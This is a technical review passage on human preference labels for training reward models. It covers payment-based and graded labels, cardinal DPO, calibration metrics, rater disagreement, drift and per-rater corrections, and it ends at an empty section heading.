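### No direct test on reward models

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on points that people divided among several outputs, so it is unknown whether this format would improve on rankings or pairwise grades.

In image classification, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) has each annotator spread probability over the possible contents of an image instead of naming one. Annotators may give numbers only for the most likely classes, or mark some as impossible, and a rule then distributes the remaining probability over the classes they left out. Such a rule could prevent outputs from accidentally receiving zero when raters split points or money among them. But image annotators are all answering the same question, because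 an image of a cat has a correct label, while raters who divide probability over "the best output" may have different ideas of what "best" means.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

In the closest experiment on language models, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters what they would pay for each improvement. Economists have long used this method to measure how much people value goods. If a rater would pay $5 for a corrected dose and $1 for better style, the first improvement should count five times as much. Ratings on a five-point scale don't support that calculation, because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1.

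Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience. The labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of outputs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. For each pair, a labeller chose the better output and entered the highest price worth paying to get it instead of the other. The labellers estimated that naming a price added 6 to 10% to the time for each pair, which is worthwhile if the prices are informative. The team didn't report measured times.

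The labellers most likely priced each pair separately instead of dividing a fixed total. A caption in the paper describes payments "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts", but the instructions to labellers mention no budget, and the conclusion proposes payments with a fixed budget as future work. Separate pricing avoids the distortions of a fixed total, but it also means that paying for one improvement never left less for another. For example, a labeller could price 5,000 improvements at $1 each without noticing that they had promised $5,000 in total.

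The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ much, but that research concerned other goods. People rarely pay for a better paragraph, so the finding may not apply to text.

Some labellers in the dataset answered in money, and others in multiples of a reference improvement worth 1. To put the answers on a common scale, the team divided each labeller's values by the standard deviation of that labeller's values. This removes differences in wealth or generosity, but it assumes that every labeller saw equally important pairs. If one labeller got most of the medical questions, the division would shrink the value of medical corrections. In a separate check, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Each training pair had only one labeller, so the data can't be used to measure how much two people's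 valuations of the same improvement would differ.

### Do the prices contain information?

Whitfill and Slocum offer as one piece of evidence against the Bradley–Terry model that the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve. But the model makes an assumption about the randomness in choices on a given pair. It doesn't predict how the values of different pairs are distributed, so the shape of the payment distribution isn't evidence for or against it.

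They also trained one language model on the payments and another on binary labels, and measured how well each model's gaps predicted payments on new pairs. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on payments. However, only that model had seen any payments, and it was trained to minimise this same error. Even if the sizes of the payments were random, learning their typical size would give it an advantage. Shuffling the payments among the pairs before training would have been a better control.

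The paper gives two examples, chosen at random from pairs with high and low payments. In the low-payment pair, worth 0.13, two adequate answers explain the term "nuclear family". In the high-payment pair, worth 6.34, the preferred output explains common data structures, and the rejected output consists only of "#NAME?". Spreadsheets display this message when they can't interpret a formula, and a list that begins with a dash can trigger it. The labeller was right to value the real answer highly, but a fault in handling the data may have created the difference. Such faults matter more with payments than with binary labels. Under a squared-error loss, if both outputs in each pair start with equal scores, the gradient on the score gap is about 49 times as large for the high-payment pair as for the low-payment one.

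### Choosing between two models

In the clearest test, Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. The labeller also gave a binary preference and a payment for each prompt. Instead of doing a full training run, they then fitted a single number, the weight on the first model in a mixture of the two.

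They fitted it once with DPO and once with a version they call cardinal DPO, which is unrelated to the conservative DPO described earlier. Cardinal DPO replaces the logistic loss with

loss = (h − w)²,

where w is the payment and h is the same gap as in DPO. With one number to fit, the result is easy to work out. DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total payment. If a labeller would pay 5 for the first model's answer on one prompt and 1 for the second model's answer on each of the others, DPO chooses the second model and cardinal DPO the first.

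Cardinal DPO chose the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did in 83.3%. The difference of 7.0 points has a standard error of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and cardinal DPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the labeller thought the models equally good, which must have happened in at least 12 of them.

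This is good evidence that people's prices carry information about trade-offs between prompts, and all of the labels came from humans. It is also a favourable test, partly because the same person supplied the prices and the overall verdict. The result therefore shows that a labeller's answers are consistent, but another labeller might disagree with both. The team had also piloted several ways of setting up the comparison and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Counting wins was already right five times out of six, even though the models differed on so few prompts.

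### Full training on the payments

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the whole dataset. They measured how often each trained model favoured the labeller's preferred output on held-out pairs.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred output | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
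| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was no better at predicting preferences overall, but it did better on the pairs that people would pay most for and worse on style, which is the pattern the method should produce. Weighting by Claude's ratings is the more independent check, because cardinal DPO had trained on payments and the ratings came from elsewhere.

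However, random guessing would score 50%, so by that standard neither method learned much about which output people prefer. The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment. The two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, the difference is about ten wins in 500 comparisons. Scores on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

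The results also depend heavily on k, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The main experiment used 0.1.

| k | DPO | Cardinal DPO | DPO, weighted by payment | Cardinal DPO, weighted by payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum describe these results as robust, and cardinal DPO is never behind. But changing k moved its unweighted score by 31 points, far more than the half-point difference between the methods in the main experiment. With the strongest penalty, both models favoured the wrong output about two times in three. Neither loss should train a model to do that, so something other than the choice of labels probably had a large effect. The advantage at k = 0.01 could be real and important, but confirming it would require repeated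 runs.

The gain was much larger in a simulation, where a reward model replaced the labellers and scored both outputs in each pair from UltraFeedback. Cardinal DPO trained on the exact difference between the scores, and DPO trained on which score was higher. Cardinal DPO ended with a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 steps it had already passed the average reward that DPO reached after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worth collecting even if they could afford only a tenth as many payments as binary labels.

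The simulation doesn't support that inference for human labels. The simulated payments had no errors, while real labellers disagreed on about a third of the shared pairs. The same reward model also supplied the differences and scored the results, so cardinal DPO learned from exact differences in the measure used to evaluate it. Even under these conditions, the ratio of steps is about seven, not ten.

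All of these experiments trained the language model directly. Whitfill and Slocum also describe a reward model that learns from payments by minimising squared error, and prove that with unlimited data it would lead to the developer's preferred language model. The proof assumes that payments measure value exactly and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying. They chose DPO for their comparison because it needs less computing power, so they didn't test whether a reward model trained on prices would outperform one trained on binary labels.

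## Calibration of raters and of reward models

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A rater's calibration depends on how often other raters choose the same output when the rater is "70% sure" of it or calls it "slightly better". A reward model's calibration depends on how often an output wins new comparisons when the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. A reward model can learn accurate probabilities from raters who exaggerate, and it can become overconfident even if every rater is careful.

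### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into groups of similar size, such as 50 to 60% and 60 to 70%, and compare each group's average prediction with what happened:

ECE = Σ over groups (share of pairs in the group) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the output won and 0 if it lost. A lower score is better.

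Suppose three reward models favour the same output in each of ten pairs. Raters choose that output in all five of the pairs numbered 1 to 5, but in only three of those numbered 6 to 10.

| Model | Prediction, pairs 1–5 | Prediction, pairs 6–10 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Z | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.155 | 0.165 |

Model X's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. Model Y's ECE is 0 because it predicts 80% for every pair and is right on 80% of them, but it gives clear and doubtful pairs the same probability. The Brier score accounts for this, and X scores better on it. All three models have the same accuracy.

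ECE is also unreliable in small samples. Five outputs that each have a true 90% chance of winning will all win 59% of the time, so X's error of 0.05 may be due to chance. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result also depends on how the researcher groups the outputs.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the true chance of a win is q, the expected score for reporting p is

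q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.21 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.30. The plain error |p − y| lacks this property. It averages 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so it encourages exaggeration.

Bradley–Terry reward models are trained with cross-entropy loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Training on binary labels can therefore produce a calibrated model in principle, as long as there are enough labels and the network can't memorise each pair.

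### How well raters' levels predict agreement

Psychologists have studied confidence since the 1970s, often using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were right more often when they felt surer, but were very overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones. Comparing two fluent answers is probably more like a hard question, since Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The analogy is loose, though, because preferences often have no correct answer.

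A direct test of raters' calibration on preference data would be to count how often, when one rater calls an output "slightly better", the other raters of that pair choose the same output. No one seems to have published this count for a large dataset, although the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would make it possible.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set aside one rater's answer for each pair in a held-out part of HelpSteer3 and checked whether the average strength of the remaining answers predicted which output that rater favoured. They counted only pairs on which the remaining raters all favoured the same output. The rater set aside agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1 to 1.5 out of 3, and 100% of the time when it was above 1.5.

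The perfect score results from how Nvidia cleaned the data. Wang and colleagues applied the same filter as in HelpSteer2, so the three answers they kept for each pair never span more than two points. If two raters favour output A with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them gave a strength of 2 or more. Any vote for B is at least three points away from that, so the filter would have removed it. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures don't imply universal agreement or establish calibration.

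In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the pairs they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. Still, both figures are below the targets Apple's developers assigned, 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for "slightly better". Different people are unlikely to agree with each other more often than people agree with themselves.

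Replacing Apple's numbers with measured agreement rates would introduce a different error. Suppose 70% of people prefer output A to output B, and everyone calls their favourite "slightly better". Two randomly chosen raters then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so 0.58 is the calibrated reading of one rater's answer. If the developer trains on this value, 70% of the labels for this pair are 0.58 and the other 30% are 0.42, which gives an average target of 0.53, whereas binary labels would average 0.70. The direction of the labels already reflects the raters' disagreement, and softening each label counts it again. A reward model that pools many similar pairs would learn a reward gap of 0.13 instead of 0.85.

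The agreement rate is the right forecast when a single label is the only information about a pair. For training, a pair's labels should instead average to the share of people who prefer A, as Liu and colleagues' condition requires. A developer would have to check this on pairs with many raters.

### Why binary labels can inflate the gaps

A dataset is separable if the network can score every chosen output above the rejected output it is paired with, which large networks can often do by memorising pairs. Binary labels then set no limit on the gap between the two scores.

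Suppose a reward model has a gap of 2 on every training pair and also on new pairs, where it picks the right output 80% of the time. Doubling its scores has these effects:

| Gap | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 80% |

The best gap for new pairs is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, but the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows. At a gap of 4, the model has a higher loss on new pairs than a model that always predicts 50%, whose loss is 0.69. Something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' runs without ties.

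A soft label of 0.8 would have stopped the reward gap at 1.39. Temperature scaling produces about the same gap without graded labels. It divides all the gaps by one number chosen on held-out data, here 2.9 for the model with a gap of 4, and leaves every ranking unchanged.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, measured how much soft labels shrink reward gaps. They trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, using five different losses. They made the soft labels by mixing the binary labels with another model's predicted probabilities, without using any human grades. On new pairs, soft labels reduced the average gap to 78 to 93% of its size under binary labels and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

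They also ran the shuffling control that most studies of graded labels lack. The table shows their results for the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Soft labels | Average gap, relative to binary labels | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| On their own pairs | 90% | 0.00 |
| Shuffled among pairs | 82% | +0.07 |
| Same softening for every pair in a group | 83% | −0.09 |

Assigning the soft labels to the wrong pairs shrank the gaps further but did not measurably reduce accuracy. For these machine-made labels, the information about individual pairs therefore affected the size of the gaps but hardly affected their direction. Lin and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the smaller gaps were more accurate.

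### Measurements on reward models

Early evidence shows better calibration than the argument about separable data might suggest. In 2022, Bai and colleagues plotted their reward models' accuracy against the gap between two outputs' scores and compared it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while those trained on both helpful and harmless data were slightly underconfident. The team trained these models on binary labels, typically for a single pass through the data, which leaves little opportunity to memorise pairs.

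Bai and colleagues tested calibration on datasets from which they had removed the weakest preferences, so the held-out comparisons contained fewer close calls than would occur in use. On unfiltered pairs, the same predictions would probably have been overconfident. Calibration also broke down on unfamiliar text. In one example the researchers wrote, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward models strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong answer to one that admitted ignorance. The researchers also found significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores far above the range they had checked.

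Newer studies mostly use benchmarks. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of reward model that also estimate their own uncertainty. Versions built on Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench. The smaller models gave many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest. These figures are favourable because the team had first discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models by ordinal regression on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, reports an ECE of 2.76% on part of RM-Bench. But the team had fitted a two-parameter correction on half of the test set, so the result shows how well a simple rescaling works, not how well calibrated the raw scores were.

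Thies and colleagues examined the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question has one correct output among four, and they converted the four scores into probabilities of being correct. The formula in their appendix divides raw scores by their sum, without the exponential that the Plackett–Luce model requires. If the code did the same, the results would mean little for models with negative scores. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

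Part of that link follows from how ECE is calculated. If a model always gives its top-ranked response a probability near 1 and the others a probability near 0, its ECE under this method is half its error rate (0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%). Among very confident models, ECE therefore adds little information beyond accuracy.

Such benchmarks also measure a different kind of calibration from the one Bai and colleagues studied. RewardBench labels one output in each pair as correct, so a model is calibrated there if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose people split 65 to 35 over two outputs and the reward model correctly predicts 65%. If the benchmark always labels the majority's favourite as correct, the model appears underconfident.

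### Judging with Confidence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict the split itself. Their models are AI judges, language models that read a prompt and two outputs and then write down the probability that output B is better. The target is the share of a population that would choose B. They tried two kinds of training, each with about 50,000 votes:

- **Vote shares.** For 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, they fine-tuned the judge to write the share of votes for B.
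- **Single votes.** For 50,000 prompts with one vote each, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², the Brier score turned upside down. A variant used a logarithmic reward.

In the single-vote version, the judge is scored against one vote rather than a probability, but because the scoring rule is proper, its expected reward is still highest when it outputs the true share of votes.

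The table shows results on 1,000 further prompts with ten votes each, for judges based on Gemma (9 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). Squared error compares the judge's probability with the share of votes.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
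| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Single votes, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Single votes, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both judges. On Gemma, temperature scaling had a slightly better ECE while adjusting only a single number, although the paper says its methods beat the baselines on every metric.

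ECE is the less suitable measure here because Li and colleagues calculated it against the majority's choice. When votes split seven to three, that choice is always counted as correct, so a judge that correctly gives it a probability of 0.7 is assigned an error of 0.3. Squared error against the vote shares doesn't have this problem. Even the best squared error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points, and the randomness of ten votes can explain only a small part of it.

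Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, cast these votes while playing randomly chosen characters, such as a safety advocate, a lover of concise answers or an everyday user. The judges therefore learned how one model's verdicts vary with its instructions. On a test set with three human experts per pair, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but that test measured only verdicts, not probabilities. The only check of probabilities against human votes used an average. Human voters preferred an older Gemma model to its successor 43% of the time, and the closest judge predicted 37%.

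For reward models, the most useful result is that training on single votes for many prompts worked better than training on vote shares for fewer prompts. The comparison in the table changes both the data and the training method, but the team also used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen judge on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. That judge did better than the untrained one but worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single votes. This supports collecting votes on new prompts rather than more votes on the same prompts when the total is fixed, even if the aim is to predict how people divide.

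The advantage of the Brier reward may not carry over to reward models. Li and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic reward made training unstable by punishing confident mistakes very heavily. In a reward model, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two scores never exceeds 1 in size, so a single mistake has less effect on training. The trained judges also became much more consistent when the order of the two outputs was swapped, but a reward model that scores each output separately has no position bias to correct.

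Even good calibration wouldn't make a judge's probabilities safe to use as soft labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge can be calibrated on average and still pull a reward model away from what people want. Suppose a judge gives its preferred response a probability of 0.7 in each of 100 pairs. People agree with the judge 60% of the time in the 50 pairs where that response is longer, and 80% of the time in the 50 where it is shorter. Average agreement is 70%, matching the judge's probability, but a reward model trained on these labels would learn to value length too highly.

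### When the size of the gaps matters

Choosing the best of several outputs requires only their order, so calibration does not affect it, but other uses do depend on calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) mentions safety checks and routing requests between models, where a developer sets a threshold and needs to know what probability a score corresponds to.

Reinforcement learning lies in between. Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the inverse of its meaning in Halpern and colleagues' formula. The factor applied to each output's original probability is e^(r/β). Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. In the table below, two prompts each have two outputs that start out equally likely and have a true gap of 1.

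| Learned gaps | β | Better output's probability, prompt 1 | Better output's probability, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Developers usually tune β by looking at the results, which corrects a uniform error of scale without measuring it. Tests of graded labels often skip this tuning. If soft labels shrink the reward gaps by 10%, keeping β fixed has the same effect as raising it by about 11%. Comparing binary and soft labels at a single β therefore mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of scale. Pearson Distance Correlation avoids this problem by ignoring scale, but it measures the reward model rather than the language model trained on it.

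No value of β can correct the errors in the last two rows, where the reward gaps are right on prompt 1 but three times too large on prompt 2. Depending on β, training would move the language model too far on prompt 2 or not far enough on prompt 1. GRPO rescales the rewards on each prompt, which removes such errors but also removes any real differences in importance between prompts.

Perfect calibration doesn't rule out errors of this kind. Khorasani and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level s:

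P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

Suppose A is better than B by 2 points on both a clear prompt, with noise level s = 1, and a confusing one, with s = 4. Raters choose A 88% of the time on the clear prompt and 62% on the confusing one. A reward model that predicts both percentages exactly has a reward gap of 2 on the clear prompt and 0.5 on the confusing one, so training treats an equally valuable improvement on the confusing prompt as a quarter of the size. You can't detect this error from the choices alone, because multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise level by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

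Khorasani and colleagues use raters' stated strengths to estimate a scale for each prompt. They modify DPO by subtracting a margin for the stated strength from the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards, then dividing the result by the prompt's scale, which they limit to between 0.5 and 2. They prove that a single pair of outputs can't determine its prompt's scale, even when the margin is known. Since most prompts in their data have only one pair, they train a small network to predict the scale from the prompt's text, using gaps from five preliminary models that hadn't been trained on that prompt.

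In a test on 800 prompts, the version with learned scales won 57.7% of comparisons against the same method with one constant scale (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.0%). A reward model rather than people judged these comparisons. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may reflect a prompt's difficulty or the preliminary models' errors as well as the raters' uncertainty.

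## Rater noise and the number of comparisons needed

Graded labels can reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs if each rating varies less than a binary vote. But raters use scales differently, which can introduce errors that binary votes don't have.

### The variance of one answer

Suppose 70% of people prefer output A to output B, and a developer wants to estimate that share from a few raters. A binary vote is 1 (for A) with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.7. Its variance, the average squared distance from 0.7, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

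If raters can instead choose among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they ideally use only the two levels nearest to 0.7, with 80% answering 0.75 and 20% answering 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01, compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a binary vote. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, so it takes 21 binary votes to match the variance of one graded answer.

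| Scale and answers used | Variance | Worth in binary votes |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, 0 or 1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Three levels, 0.5 or 1 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| Five levels, 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Five levels, but only 0 or 1 | 0.21 | 1 |

In the last row, every rater is certain and picks an end of the scale, so the extra levels add nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that any answers with the right average are a mixture of two-level patterns like these, so the variance on a five-level scale is between 0.01 and 0.21. A few certain raters remove much of the gain from the extra levels. If half the raters answer in the ideal way and half are certain, the variance is 0.11, and a graded answer is worth about two votes.

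### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Graded answers may also have the wrong average. The expected squared error of an estimate from n answers is

error = bias² + variance / n,

so a constant bias of 0.1 adds 0.01 however many raters answer.

| Answers | Binary votes | Ideal five-level answers | The same with a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
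| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

With one answer per pair, the biased graded label is still much more accurate than a binary vote. With 20 answers the two methods are equally accurate, and with 100 the binary votes have about a fifth of the graded labels' error. Because a reward model pools similar pairs, a bias that recurs across them does as much harm as it would with 100 raters on one pair. This holds even though most pairs get only one label, which seems to favour grading.

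How much this matters depends on the kind of bias. Raters who avoid the ends of a scale might report 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.4 instead of 0.3, which shrinks the reward gaps but keeps the order. A shift of 0.1 towards longer outputs would reverse the preference in every pair where people prefer the shorter output by 55 to 45. Binary votes can also be biased towards longer outputs.

### How often raters disagree

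If a share q of people prefer output A, two random raters disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of one vote. Disagreement rates therefore measure the noise in binary labels. Stiennon and colleagues' raters disagreed on 28% of pairs, which implies an average variance of 0.14. The pair in the example has a disagreement rate of 42%, so it is harder to judge than their average pair.

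According to Apple's 2025 technical report on its language models, graders disagreed on about 20 to 30% of a random sample of its preference data. The prompts in these cases were usually subjective, difficult or obscure, and graders also struggled to agree when the outputs' overall helpfulness was hard to assess. The report doesn't give the number of graders per pair, so the 20 to 30% may not be the rate at which two graders disagree. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers disagreed about a third of the time, and Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers disagreed with the researchers on 37% of comparisons.

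Some rater noise comes from people changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their comparisons after three days favoured the same output 68% of the time. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so fewer than 32% of the choices reversed.

A finer scale can reduce the noise from hesitation, because an undecided rater can pick a middle level, but it can't do much about differences in taste. The raters who split over the political joke were all certain, so they would use the ends of any scale.

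### Differences in scale use

Two raters with the same opinion may choose different levels on a graded scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five for each of three categories. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. An average score mixes the quality of a painting with its raters' habits in using the scale. Comparisons reduce this problem because raters decide only which of two paintings is better.

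The experts' rankings of the paintings agreed more when the team derived them from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the comparison-based rankings still agreed more when the team used equal numbers of each. Ties in the ratings may explain some of the difference, since a five-point scale can't fully order 50 paintings.

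A graded comparison records which response a rater prefers and how strongly. The direction of the preference should be about as reliable as in a plain comparison, but raters can differ in how they use the strength scale, as they can with scores.

A rater's strictness can also depend on the question. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent at work. A reviewer could be stricter than colleagues on graded items but more lenient on a yes-or-no flag for serious failures. Differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%, so the choice of reviewer affected scores far more than any change in the agent did.

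### Drift during the work

Raters' labelling also changes as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. They gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. Long runs of one label became more common in the batches where agreement fell most. The pattern suggests fatigue, although less varied texts would also lengthen the runs.

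*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes people who each labelled 200 images in one session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another improved early, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is. Unlike these images, preferences have no correct labels, so a developer can't easily tell a tired rater from one whose standards have changed.

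Drift in raters' judgments averages out if raters shift in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could push many raters the same way for a long time, in which case averaging would not remove the shift and the reward model would learn it. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and present no measurements.

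### Correcting for the rater

The simplest correction rescales each rater's scores:

z = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation.

*QoNext* (2025) standardised 15,768 ratings of language models' answers, given on a scale from 1 to 5, by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. For example, if a lenient rater averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a strict one averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a 4 from the lenient rater becomes −0.5 and a 3 from the strict rater becomes +0.5.

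For graded comparisons, a developer should divide each rater's scores by their spread without subtracting the rater's average. If a rater's average score is 2, subtracting it turns "slightly better", coded as 1, into −1, which indicates a preference for the other output. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments in this way.

Z-scores also treat the steps between levels as equal. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which collected scores for critiques of edited images, used percentiles instead. One way to calculate a percentile is to add the share of a rater's scores below a given level to half the share at that level. A top score of 5 is then at the 98th percentile for a rater who gives it to 4% of items, and at the 80th for one who gives it to 40%. *ReasonEdit* averaged the percentiles across raters and converted the result to a continuous training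 target.

Like Whitfill and Slocum's payments, both corrections can remove real differences if raters judged different material. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters, so that a developer can compare their scores on the same items. That comparison wouldn't reveal a drift that all raters share.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects the reward model's predictions instead of the labels. For rater j, the method predicts

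score = αⱼ × r + βⱼ,

where r is the reward model's score, αⱼ describes how far the rater stretches the scale, and βⱼ is the rater's general leniency. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the uncertainty of this estimate. When the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway.

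On PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored outputs from 0 to 100, a single line fitted to all 1,394 raters predicted scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average line reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. In a test on coherence ratings, however, predictions became worse with two of three Llama-based models.

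The reward model's ranking accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting all of one rater's scores doesn't reorder them. Most of the gain came from leniency, which appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward scores. Leniency cancels out when one person compares two outputs, so graded comparisons would probably benefit less.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers could also discard raters who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such raters by comparing the scores each person gave to identical or similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100.

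In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't have used them to screen out these raters in advance.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may create part of this pattern. Two scores between 90 and 100 can't differ by 15 points, so a consistency filter favours people who rate almost every prompt in that range because they find nearly everything harmful. Removing inconsistent raters reduces noise but may add bias. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model, and their data are scores for single items, not comparisons.

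### Tests with human graded answers

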